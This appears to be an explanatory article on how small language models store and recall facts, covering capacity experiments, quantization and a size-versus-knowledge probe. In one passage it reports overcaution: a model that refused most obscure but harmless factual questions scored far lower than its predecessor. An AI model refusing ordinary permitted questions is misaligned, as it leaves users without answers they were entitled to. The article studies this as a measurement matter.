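# World knowledge in small language models, and how fluent answers mislead tests of it

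## What it means for a small language model to know something

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Small language models can run on modest hardware, often a laptop or a phone. Their text is fluent, meaning grammatical, well organised and confident, whether or not it is true. Much of it is true, but researchers disagree about how many facts about the world such a model holds, how much it holds about causes and effects, and how often its right answers come from something other than this knowledge.

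Suppose a small model is asked where the rock band Oasis played their first concert, and it replies, fluently and correctly, that they played at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use the example of Oasis's first concert to show that a wrong answer can have more than one cause, and the same is true of a right answer.

### How predicting the next word stores facts

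*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes how a language model works. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model then computes a probability for every token that might come next, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely next time.

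A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. After the words "Oasis played their first gig at the", general patterns of English make the name of a venue likely, but they do not favour the Boardwalk over thousands of other venues. To give "Boardwalk" a high probability, the model needs something in its parameters that links this venue to this band. Training creates that link because it reduces prediction error.

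Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this in a model of 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They then tested it on sentence patterns it had never seen used for that person, so it could not answer by recalling a whole sentence. They compared its error with the lowest error possible for a model that has learned only how common each attribute value is overall. That error equals the entropy of the values, −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the share of people with value v. With 100 equally common birthplaces, such a model would give the right one a probability of 1%. A model that does better must have learned something about the individual.

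Learning went through three phases. The model quickly picked up the overall frequencies, so its sentences about birthplaces ended in plausible cities. Its score then stayed at the no-knowledge level for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Only after that, long after its wording had become plausible, did it begin to connect particular people with their attributes. While the score was flat, the model was building a mechanism for looking up facts. Early layers gather the parts of a name, later layers work roughly like a table from names to attributes, and a final step picks out the attribute that the sentence calls for. When Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others, the rarest people delayed the last phase. Real text contains very many facts that each appear only a few times, which researchers call the long tail.

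### Which models count as small

Researchers give a model's size as its number of parameters, with 1B meaning one billion. "Small" has no official limit, but here it means up to about 15B. Chang and Bergen put the usual range for language models in 2023 at 100 million to 500 billion parameters.

Models called "small" at the end of 2026 vary widely in size. Lacombe and Martins (2026) announced a Google model for laptops in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. It has 11.95B parameters, and Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* that it needs 16 GB of memory. The five models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, a release for researchers dated 30 November 2026, are much smaller, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, is at the upper edge of the category. It has 15B parameters but uses only 2.77B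 of them for any one token, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026). The total number of parameters indicates how much a model can store, and the active number indicates how much computing each token requires.

These models are all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, so their sizes are public. But a model's name can be misleading about its size. Gemma 4 E2B, a version for phones, has 2.3B "effective" parameters, but Google DeepMind gives its total as 5.1B, including the large tables it uses for quick lookups.

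### Four explanations of one correct answer

The most generous reading of the Boardwalk reply is that the model stores the fact and can use it. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish this kind of knowledge, such as knowing that Paris is France's capital, from memorising the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". A model with usable knowledge should still name the Boardwalk when someone asks about the debut of the Gallagher brothers' band. A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it learned it. Recall is retrieving an encoded fact when the question is asked differently.

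A model may have learned only the familiar wording of a fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) produced this condition deliberately in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained one copy of a 410-million-parameter model on a set of invented capitals written as plain statements, and a second copy on the same facts in five forms, including questions and short labels. They then taught both copies a new set of capitals using only statements. Given the prompt "The capital of X is", each copy answered correctly more than 99% of the time. Given "- Capital of X:", the copy with varied practice was right 97.7% of the time and the other was never right, even after four times as much training on the new facts. A tester who used only the first prompt would have judged the two copies equal.

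A model can also get the Boardwalk right by guessing. Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club, so a model that merely links the city's bands with a few of its venues will sometimes be right. Multiple-choice tests make guessing easier. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average (the chance level), and loose associations can lift a model well above that. A tester can catch a guess by asking the same question about an invented Manchester band and checking whether the model names the Boardwalk again. A confident tone doesn't show that a model knows the answer. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models made overconfident predictions about people who weren't in the training data, and that this began at the same stage of training as the models learned real facts about others.

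Finally, the question may have been in the training data together with its answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, are easy to find on the web, but that this alone does not prove that any model memorised them. The follow-up experiment therefore tested six models on three forms of each question: the original, a version in entirely different words, and a version that describes the subject indirectly through some property or event. A model that depends on having seen the question should score lower as the wording changes, but so should a model that has learned the fact only in its familiar wording. Rewording therefore has to be combined with another check, such as asking the model to complete an ordinary sentence from an article. If the developer publishes the training data, as Ai2 does for Olmicro,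 researchers can also search it for the question.

No single follow-up separates all four explanations, but three together do. The table gives the pattern that each explanation predicts.

| Follow-up | Stored and usable | Familiar wording only | Good guess | Test item in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At which venue did the Gallagher brothers' band make its debut?" | Boardwalk | Fails | Boardwalk | Fails |
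| Complete: "Oasis played their first gig at the" | Boardwalk | Boardwalk | Boardwalk | Probably fails |
| "Where did [an invented Manchester band] play their first concert?" | Another answer, or none | Another answer, or none | Boardwalk | Another answer, or none |

A model may know one fact reliably and guess the next, so researchers need to test hundreds of facts before a pattern means much. Wrong answers can also mislead. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues found that models often could not produce the answer to such a reversed question, yet could pick it from a list of options as easily as the answer to a direct question. This suggests the models had stored the link in some form, even when they could not retrieve it.

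### Knowing facts, knowing causes and writing well

Calderon and colleagues use "factual knowledge" to mean the ability to answer short questions correctly without outside tools. Many products rely on such tools through retrieval, in which the software gives the model documents or search results to answer from. If the Boardwalk's name appears in a search result, a model can answer correctly by reading it there, without having known it. The definition does allow thinking, the text that many models generate to themselves before they answer, because it draws only on the model's parameters and the question.

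The patterns that make text fluent occur much more often than any one fact. Researchers study grammar with minimal pairs, two test items that differ only in the point being tested, such as "the boy eats" and "the boy eat". Chang and Bergen report that models consistently give the grammatical version the higher probability and that they learn most of this early in training. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes testing facts in the same way, by comparing the probabilities of "Paris", "London" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is". This tests for the fact without asking for a well-written answer. A higher probability for "Paris" shows an association, but not whether it holds when the prompt is worded differently.

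Some researchers try to separate language from facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. Such a model can learn how English sentences about concerts are written, but it cannot learn to connect Oasis with the Boardwalk. In use, software hides the names in the question and puts them back into the reply. The reply could read as naturally as any other while taking all its facts from documents the user supplies.

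Causal knowledge is knowing what causes what, for example that smoking causes cancer. A model can learn this from text just as it can learn the name of a venue, because many authors have written it down. Causal inference is the separate ability to work out, from a stated structure and numbers, what an intervention would do, whatever the variables are called. Suppose that zib is present in half of all cases. Lum occurs in 80% of cases with zib and in 20% of cases without it. Wof appears exactly when zib does and has no effect on lum. Among cases with wof, lum therefore occurs 80% of the time. But if someone switches wof on everywhere, lum occurs in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of all cases, the same as before. Stored facts can't help a model solve this problem, because the words are meaningless. A model may correctly state that smoking causes cancer and still get the zib problem wrong.

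### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Reliability is how far a user can trust the answers it does give. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. The first answers 25, gets 20 right and says it does not know the other 75, which researchers call abstention. The second answers all 100 and gets 40 right. The second is twice as accurate, but it produces 60 hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, while the first produces 5. A user who cannot check the answers may well be better off with the first. If each right answer earns one point and each false one loses a point, the first model scores 15 and the second −20.

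Larger models are not always more reliable. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave the 15B MiniCPM5 a score of −2 and the 27B Qwen3.8 a score of −6 on a test that rewards correct answers and penalises hallucinations. The smaller model does not necessarily hold more facts, since it could hold fewer and still score higher by guessing less often. Google DeepMind warns users of its Gemma 4 models, large and small, that "they are not knowledge bases" and may give false or outdated statements.

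### Two views of the same answers

On one view, small models have knowledge in the ordinary sense, but less of it than large models. They have room for fewer facts and lose many of the rarely mentioned ones, but they can apply the facts they hold to questions they have never seen. The biography experiment supports this view, since a model of only 44 million parameters gave the right attributes in sentences that were new to it. A result from Calderon and colleagues also supports it. They compared questions close to the source text with more natural rewordings across 13 models, three of them between 1B and 12B parameters, and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests.

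The opposing view is that small models get answers right largely through surface patterns such as familiar sentences, frequent word pairs and lucky associations, and that fluent wording makes this look like understanding. The capitals experiment by Jang and colleagues is strong evidence for this view, because one change in the form of the request took a model's score from near-perfect to zero. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) studied 31 models in a different situation, where the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised, for example by claiming that Oasis formed in London before asking where the band formed. Rephrasing the question could by itself change how often a model kept to its memorised answer by up to 80 percentage points.

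These findings conflict less than they seem to. Jang and colleagues taught invented facts through a single sentence pattern, whereas a well-known fact about Oasis appears in training data in many wordings, and Zucchet and colleagues also varied the sentences in their biographies. The capitals result therefore applies mainly to facts that a model has seen in only one form, which probably describes much of the long tail. The comparison that found no phrasing effect is also limited, because its smallest model gets most of the facts wrong under any wording and so has few right answers that a change of wording could turn wrong. Both views may be correct about different facts in the same model. The remaining dispute is over how many facts fit each view, and how much a correct answer to one question lets a user infer about the next. It does not depend on whether models "truly" understand language,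 a question Chang and Bergen decline to answer.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that proportion. Researchers who train a model themselves control every fact it sees, so they can measure how many facts fit into a given number of parameters. Comparisons of released models show how factual accuracy changes with size, though the training text usually changes too. Asking about one fact in several ways helps separate facts a model lacks from facts it holds but cannot retrieve. Minimal pairs, and causal problems that replace familiar words with made-up ones, remove the associations that make guessing easy. Studies of test formats and of human and automated graders matter because a multiple-choice list or a polished style can raise a score without any added knowledge. Measurements in everyday use record what a model does when it has no answer, which accuracy alone does not capture.

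## How many facts fit in a given number of parameters

When researchers invent the facts that a model learns, they can measure its knowledge in bits. A fact with D equally likely values contains log₂ D bits, so a coin toss result contains 1 bit and a birth city drawn from 200 contains 7.6 bits. Dividing the bits a model has learned by its number of parameters gives its capacity in bits per parameter.

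### Measuring knowledge with invented biographies

The standard figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, part of a series of controlled experiments. They began with a program that invented people, picking each person's name from 160 million possibilities, birth date from 67,200, birth city from 200, university from 300, major from 100, employer from 263 and pronoun from two. Each pick was random and independent, so a person's university gives no information about their employer. Multiplying the numbers of options for everything except the name gives the number of possible profiles, S₀, and log₂ S₀ is 47.6. A model that has stored every fact about a person therefore holds 47.6 bits about them, plus a few for the name.

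The program then turned each profile into six English sentences. It chose each sentence from about 50 patterns and shuffled the order, so a person's biography almost never appeared twice in the same form. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies alone, until each fact had appeared 1,000 times, which they call 1,000 exposures.

To find out what a model had learned, they looked at the probability q that it gave to each correct value. An attribute with D options then counts for log₂ D + log₂ q bits. For a birth city, a model that spreads its bets evenly has q = 1/200 and scores 0. A model that gives the right city a 50% chance scores 6.6 bits, and one that is certain of it scores the full 7.6. Words such as "spent her early years in" earn nothing, so fluency brings no credit. For N people and P parameters, the capacity is

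R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − attribute loss)] / P

Here N₀ is the 160 million possible names, and each loss is −log₂ q for a person's name or for all their attributes together, averaged over people. The name loss is at least log₂ N, because no model can predict whose biography comes next. A model that reaches this minimum has learned log₂(N₀/N) bits per person about which names exist, or 7.3 bits each for a million people. Their biographies then hold about 55 million bits in total, so a model storing 2 bits per parameter needs about 27 million parameters.

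Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that, apart from small terms, no model can predict random biographies this well unless its parameters contain at least that many bits. In the experiments, peak capacity was at least 2 bits per parameter for datasets of 10,000 to 10 million people, and no model exceeded 2.3. When the data contained 1.8 bits per parameter or less, models learned nearly all of it. The models' depth and width made little difference.

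### Rare facts, model design and junk data

The 2-bit figure applies when each fact appears 1,000 times in training. When facts appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

Model design mattered only for those rarer facts. At 1,000 exposures, the Llama and Mistral designs matched the older GPT-2. GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers also matched it, even though researchers widely suppose that these layers act as the model's memory (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). At 100 exposures, Llama and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and removing the feed-forward layers reduced GPT-2's capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), therefore compares designs at 100 exposures.

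Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which, like MiniCPM5, use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet its capacity per parameter, counting all its parameters, was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. This supports using the total number of parameters to estimate how much such a model can store.

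Junk data reduced capacity the most. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. With 100 exposures to each useful biography in the remaining eighth, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Junk that repeated the same thousand people did no harm, presumably because a model learns such text quickly and then has little left to gain from it. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography also helped, so that capacity fell by a factor of 2 instead of 20. Developers could do something similar by putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph.

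### Why random text gives a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens, each picked from a set of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string contains 704 bits, and it has no grammar, names or facts. They calculated how much a model could shorten the description of its own training data and counted the bits saved as memorised. As they added strings, the saving grew and then levelled off, and they took its maximum as the model's capacity.

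The 3.6-bit figure measures how much arbitrary text a model can store, while the 2-bit figure measures how much it can store as facts it can look up. In the random-string experiment, every token that the model can predict from the tokens before it counts, and the tokens always come in the same order. In the biography experiment, only names and attributes count, and the model has to find an attribute from the name in sentences that keep changing. It also has to learn the sentence patterns, which uses parameters without adding to the score.

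Sentence patterns probably do not explain the whole gap. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on bare triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with one token for each item. They searched for the smallest model that got every triple right within 40,000 exposures. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, these models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the biography figure. Looking up a value by name seems to use capacity even when there is no grammar to learn.

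The main finding of the same experiment, by Basareh and colleagues, was that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. This is compatible with the 2-bit rule's roughly constant number of bits per parameter, because the model also needs a table with one such list for every person, place or relation. The table grows along with the facts, and in the largest experiment it contained 99% of all parameters.

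### From bits to a number of facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1B parameters can hold 2 billion bits. If the facts are the founding years of companies, spread evenly over a known range of 500 years, each one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, so the model has room for about 222 million of them. The table repeats this calculation with the other capacities that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

| Training condition | Bits per parameter | Founding years in a 1B model |
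|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 222 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 111 million |
| 1,000 exposures, weights rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 78 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 6 million |

Even the first row is only an upper bound, because it assumes the model stores nothing but years. The model also has to know which companies exist. If that takes 7 bits per company, as it did for each of a million invented people, the count falls to 125 million. A useful model also needs grammar and general skills, which compete with facts for space. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found that a model memorised fewer facts when it also had to learn a task such as judging the sentiment of reviews. However, real founding years bunch together, and if 90% of the companies date from the latest 64 years, a year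 takes a little under 7 bits instead of 9.

Lu and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 1,000B parameters to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes over the data. They put Wikidata at 15 billion facts, which works out to about 67 parameters per fact, compared with 4.5 for a founding year at 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li are far more optimistic, and suggest that a 7B model could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

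Much of this discrepancy comes from what each group counts. Many Wikidata values are harder to specify than a year. Picking one item out of 134 million takes 27 bits, or 13.5 parameters at 2 bits each. At 100 exposures capacity halves, so the same item takes 27 parameters. A stricter test may account for some of the rest. Lu and colleagues counted a fact only if the model reproduced the whole value exactly, and they required this for 95% of the facts, whereas a nearly right answer still adds to a count in bits. In their results, capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes.

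Both large estimates are also less certain than the experiments behind them. The largest model that Lu and colleagues trained had 0.5B parameters, so the Wikidata figure extrapolates a linear trend to a model more than a thousand times larger. The claim about Wikipedia and textbooks assumes that their 20.5 billion words contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which nobody measured.

Many real facts repeat or follow from others, which makes it harder still to say how many a model can hold. Lu and colleagues taught a model who runs each company and which company each person runs. The model needed as much capacity for these reversed facts as for unrelated ones. It also saved no capacity on facts it could have derived, such as the difference in longitude between two companies. Basareh and colleagues found a similar result for symmetric and two-step relations when they tuned only the learning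 rate and batch size. With more thorough tuning, their models needed less width for related facts than for independent ones. The wasted capacity may therefore come partly from how researchers train models.

### A stored biography that cannot answer a question

A model can use some of its capacity to store a fact and still be unable to answer questions about it. In an earlier part of the biography series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people, with the facts always in the same order. The models memorised the text almost perfectly. The researchers then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested them on the other half. Average accuracy was 9.7%, and most of that came from birth dates, which always came directly after the name.

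A shortage of parameters cannot explain the failure, since one of the models had 682 million, or nearly 7,000 for each person. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, but only to 41% when the five differed in wording and kept the same sentence order.

To find the reason, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. In models trained on one biography per person, the classifier did no better than guessing just after the name and succeeded only just before the employer appeared. These models had tied the employer to the combination of birth date, city and university that preceded it. A question supplies only the name, so it lacks the details these models needed to recall the employer. In models trained on five varied biographies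 per person, the classifier could read the employer almost perfectly straight after the name.

In the later capacity experiment, biographies with one fixed wording still gave nearly 2 bits per parameter, although facts learned this way are almost impossible to extract. The main 2-bit result does describe usable facts, because those biographies varied in wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed with questions that the models could retrieve most of the facts. For facts that appear on a single web page, or in copies of the same sentence, the number of stored bits is a poor guide to how many questions a model could answer.

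Other training text can partly make up for a lack of variety. When the researchers mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. Adding some "celebrities" with many varied biographies also made facts about everyone else easier to extract. Web text contains plenty of both, so rare facts may be easier to retrieve from a model trained on it than the 9.7% result suggests.

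### Sentence patterns first, rare facts last

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of what a model leaves out when it has too few parameters to store everything. The theory treats training as a form of compression, in which the best use of a parameter is whatever most improves prediction over the whole body of text. This favours sentence patterns, because they recur far more often than any one fact.

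In their mathematical model, each sentence combines a pattern with a fact. The set of patterns is fixed, while the number of facts keeps growing and most facts are rare. After N training sentences, the avoidable error per sentence shrinks roughly as 1/N for patterns but only as 1/N^(1−α) for facts, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when rare facts make up more of the text. If α is 0.5, training on 100 times as much text cuts the error on patterns to a hundredth but the error on facts only to a tenth. This fits the order in which Zucchet and colleagues saw their model learn.

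The theory makes a similar prediction about model size. A model that can store C bits does best by storing the most frequent facts, down to a rank roughly proportional to C, and using no capacity on the rest. More training does not help it learn facts below that cutoff. Pan and colleagues tested this with invented biographies in which some people appeared much more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent people, while larger models also learned less frequent ones. Even after thorough training, small models hallucinated about people whose frequency fell below a threshold that depended on model size, including some who had appeared many times in the training data.

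The theory assumes that a model divides its space in the best possible way, which real training does not guarantee. Lu and colleagues trained a model to name each book's author, and it got 76% right, but it got none right after further training on the longitudes of companies. A model may therefore lose a rare fact that appears only early in training, even if it has room to store it.

### Invented facts and natural text

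Zucchet and colleagues point out an advantage of using invented biographies, which is that no fact follows from any other, so a correct answer must come from memory rather than reasoning. Natural facts are connected, so a model can guess some that it hasn't stored. When Lu and colleagues asked a 44-million-parameter model about companies it had never seen, it got some answers right for most types of fact. It could guess a company's longitude, for instance, if the company's name included the name of a region. A model tested on natural facts can therefore answer more questions correctly than it has facts stored.

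The bit count also can't be calculated for natural text, because that requires a complete list of the facts, their possible values and how often each one appears, and nobody has such a list for the web. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) instead uses factual answers to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. Invented triples cover only a narrow kind of knowledge, such as a person's birth city, which is one value attached to one name. An explanation of why bread rises links several processes, and no capacity experiment has measured how many bits it takes to store.

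Some experiments come closer to real training by mixing biographies of invented people into ordinary web pages. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) did this with models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When biographies made up a small share of the text, training for longer barely helped. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as the share shrank. In real training, a model may therefore fail to learn rare facts because too little of the text mentions them, well before it runs out of parameters.

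### What compressing the weights removes

People who run small models on laptops and phones often use compressed versions. Models usually store each parameter in 16 bits, and this compression, called quantization, reduces that to 8, 4 or fewer. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, rounding to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7.

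Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, repeated the test with several compression methods and found heavier damage at 4 bits. An uncompressed model of about 25 million parameters stored 1.72 bits per parameter. It kept nearly all of this when compressed to 8 bits, but only 0.12 to 0.17 bits per parameter remained at 4 bits, and nothing measurable remained at 3 bits. Models trained at 4-bit precision from the start stored far more, about 1.0 bit per parameter, or 1.2 with a better training schedule.

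The usual measures of quality can hide such losses. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also trained models whose main weights could take only three values. With 25 million parameters, these models stored one-eleventh as much knowledge as uncompressed ones, but their perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, rose only 1.6-fold. Part of the measured loss came from a training fault involving birth months, and a different way of counting showed no drop at this size, so it is unclear how much knowledge these models lost.

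*Bits and Memories* (2026) reports the same imbalance in models trained on ordinary text. Rounding the weights of a 410-million-parameter model to 4 bits removed a bit under half of its general ability to predict text but nearly three-quarters of the passages it had memorised. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) similarly found that heavily compressed small models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define.

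Compression seems to harm factual recall less in released models, however. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that it generally reduced recall, especially in the smaller models of each family, but never enough to rule out its use. In some cases recall improved. The results probably differ because Paudel and Sheshappanavar gave their models more facts than they could hold, leaving no spare capacity, while a released model may have some. *Through a Compressed Lens* also did not test 1-bit and 2-bit compression, which should do the most damage.

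### Keeping facts in a separate store

If storing facts leaves fewer parameters for skills, developers can add separate parameters for facts. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, added lookup tables of up to 128B parameters to models of up to 8B parameters. The tables added little computation because the model used only a few entries for each token. The enlarged models outperformed ordinary ones that used more than twice as much computation, and the gains were largest on factual tasks.

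Researchers at Apple extended this idea in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025). A small model handles language and common knowledge, while a bank of 4.6 billion parameters holds rarer facts. For each prompt, the software fetches only the relevant block. A 160-million-parameter model with an 18-million-parameter block performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. On the rarest items in one factual test, fetched memory raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 17% to 83%.

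Neither design has to store more than 2 bits per parameter. The Apple model uses as much compute as a model of 178 million parameters, but its knowledge is in a store of more than 4 billion parameters, which the device or a server still has to hold. But most of these parameters can stay in cheap storage until they are needed for a prompt.

Other designs store facts outside the parameters. *KARLA* (2026) describes limited-memory models, whose training does not reward them for predicting factual values they could look up, so they learn to consult a database instead of memorising those values. *Co-LMLM* (2026) replaces the database with a more flexible index and trains the model to decide when to search it. Developers can then correct a fact by editing the database or index, but the model depends on that external store for facts an ordinary model would try to recall.

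## How factual recall rises with size in released models

Outsiders rarely know which facts a released model saw in training, or how often, but they can ask many models the same questions and compare their scores with their sizes. This method can't isolate the effect of size, because models of different sizes usually also differ in their training text and in how their developers taught them to answer. But it covers the models people use, including some that are hundreds of times larger than those in the capacity experiments.

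The theory of Pan and colleagues predicts that models store the most frequent facts first, so larger models should know more rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues reported this pattern in 2023. According to the summary of their work in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the accuracy of BLOOM models on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison to dozens of newer models.

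### A test of facts that reasoning cannot supply

Bojie Li of the company Pine AI designed the test in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to measure only stored facts. It has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity, and leaves out any whose answer follows from a rule or a calculation. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. It could not write the hard ones, because a model can only write questions about facts it has stored, so Li took those from Wikidata and from databases of computer scientists. For questions about a scientist, the model has to name the person's research field and also one paper, system, employer or co-author, because it could otherwise get full marks by guessing a popular field.

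The table shows a sample question for each tier, the model size at which Li expected reliable answers to begin, and how much accuracy rose with each tenfold increase in size.

| Tier | Sample question | Expected size | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Norway? | 0.1B–0.5B | 7 points |
| 2 | Who composed the Enigma Variations? | 0.5B–7B | 14 points |
| 3 | In what year was the Battle of Hastings? | 7B–32B | 28 points |
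| 4 | What is Peter Druschel's field in computer science? | 32B–235B | 30 points |
| 5 | In what year was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 235B–1,000B | 22 points |
| 6 | What is Jeffrey Helt's field in computer science? | 1,000B–10,000B | 8 points |
| 7 | In what country is Tadekho Hill? | Over 10,000B | 2 points |

A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters, this score rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for 91% of the variance in scores. On the fitted line, a 1B model scores about 24%, an 8B model 39% and a 1,000B model 72%. Doubling a model's size adds a little under 5 points at any starting size, so that gain takes 1B more parameters for a 1B model and 1,000B more for a 1,000B model.

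A typical 8B model scores 39% by getting most of the easy questions right and very few of the obscure ones. Within a tier, accuracy stays low until models reach a certain size, then climbs and levels off. On tier 3, for example, models below 1B score close to zero, while the largest open-weight models reach 97%. The overall line is straight because it averages seven such curves, each of which climbs at a different size.

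The same trend appears within a single family of models, where training methods differ less. Calderon and colleagues found that the 1B-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts they tested, compared with 23% for the 27B version.

### How much of the fit is built in

Li sorted questions into tiers using six reference models, from a 0.5B Qwen to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into tier 3, for instance, if a 32B model answered it correctly and a 7B model did not. A question's tier can therefore depend on a single answer. The date of the Battle of Hastings, among the most famous in English history, is probably in tier 3 only because one 7B model got it wrong.

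Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, which removed about 15% of the candidates. Li reasoned that such reversals usually come from ambiguous questions, and many probably do. But some must involve facts that the smaller model had learned and the larger one had not. Dropping those questions makes knowledge look more orderly than it is, and size look like a better predictor of it.

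Five of the six reference models were also among the 93 that Li used to fit the line. When Li predicted each model's size from a line fitted to the others, R² was 0.907, so no single model produces the trend. But this check does not correct for how the questions were selected, because every refit used the same ones.

In the most detailed reply, *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis of the first version. They flagged 131 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Many of these named a scientist who shared a name with another researcher. That version subtracted a point for each false answer, and the paper stated that a tier score could fall below zero, but they found that the code raised every negative score to zero. This mostly helped small models, which gave more false answers. Without the adjustment, R² fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

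Li answered that AI agents had generated the paper and code in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them before release. Li also accepted that the method could not reliably estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Estimates for the largest of those models had dropped from about 10,000B parameters to 1,500B after Sturb and LawrenceC's corrections. The results above come from the revised version, which removes 89 faulty questions and gives false answers zero points instead of a penalty.

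R² is high again under the new scoring, which means that the number of questions small models answer correctly follows their size closely. Their number of false answers depends much more on how the developer trained them to behave. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed on obscure questions, they gave a false answer 89% to 97% of the time instead of declining. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and mini gave false answers in only 3% to 4% of such cases.

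Refusals can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is, because declining to answer scores the same as not knowing. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so most of the drop probably comes from refusals. Li left models with extreme refusal rates out of the 93, which also tightens the fit. Lucky guesses, in contrast, raise scores. The median model scored about 8% on the tier 7 questions, which no reference model could answer.

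Even after these choices, a single model's score gives only a rough estimate of its size. Li's 90% prediction range extends from the estimate by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so a model that scores like a typical 8B model could have anywhere from 2.5B to 26B parameters.

### Which facts the smaller models miss

Li's results suggest that the long tail includes many facts about famous people and places, though it is usually described in terms of obscure ones. For 78 questions about places and institutions, views of the relevant Wikipedia page correlated strongly (0.77) with the share of models that answered correctly. But popularity helped models recall names much more than founding or opening years. Models supplied the right name 73% of the time for well-known subjects, those with articles in at least 16 languages, and 30% of the time for obscure ones. For founding or opening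 years, the figures were 47% and 26%.

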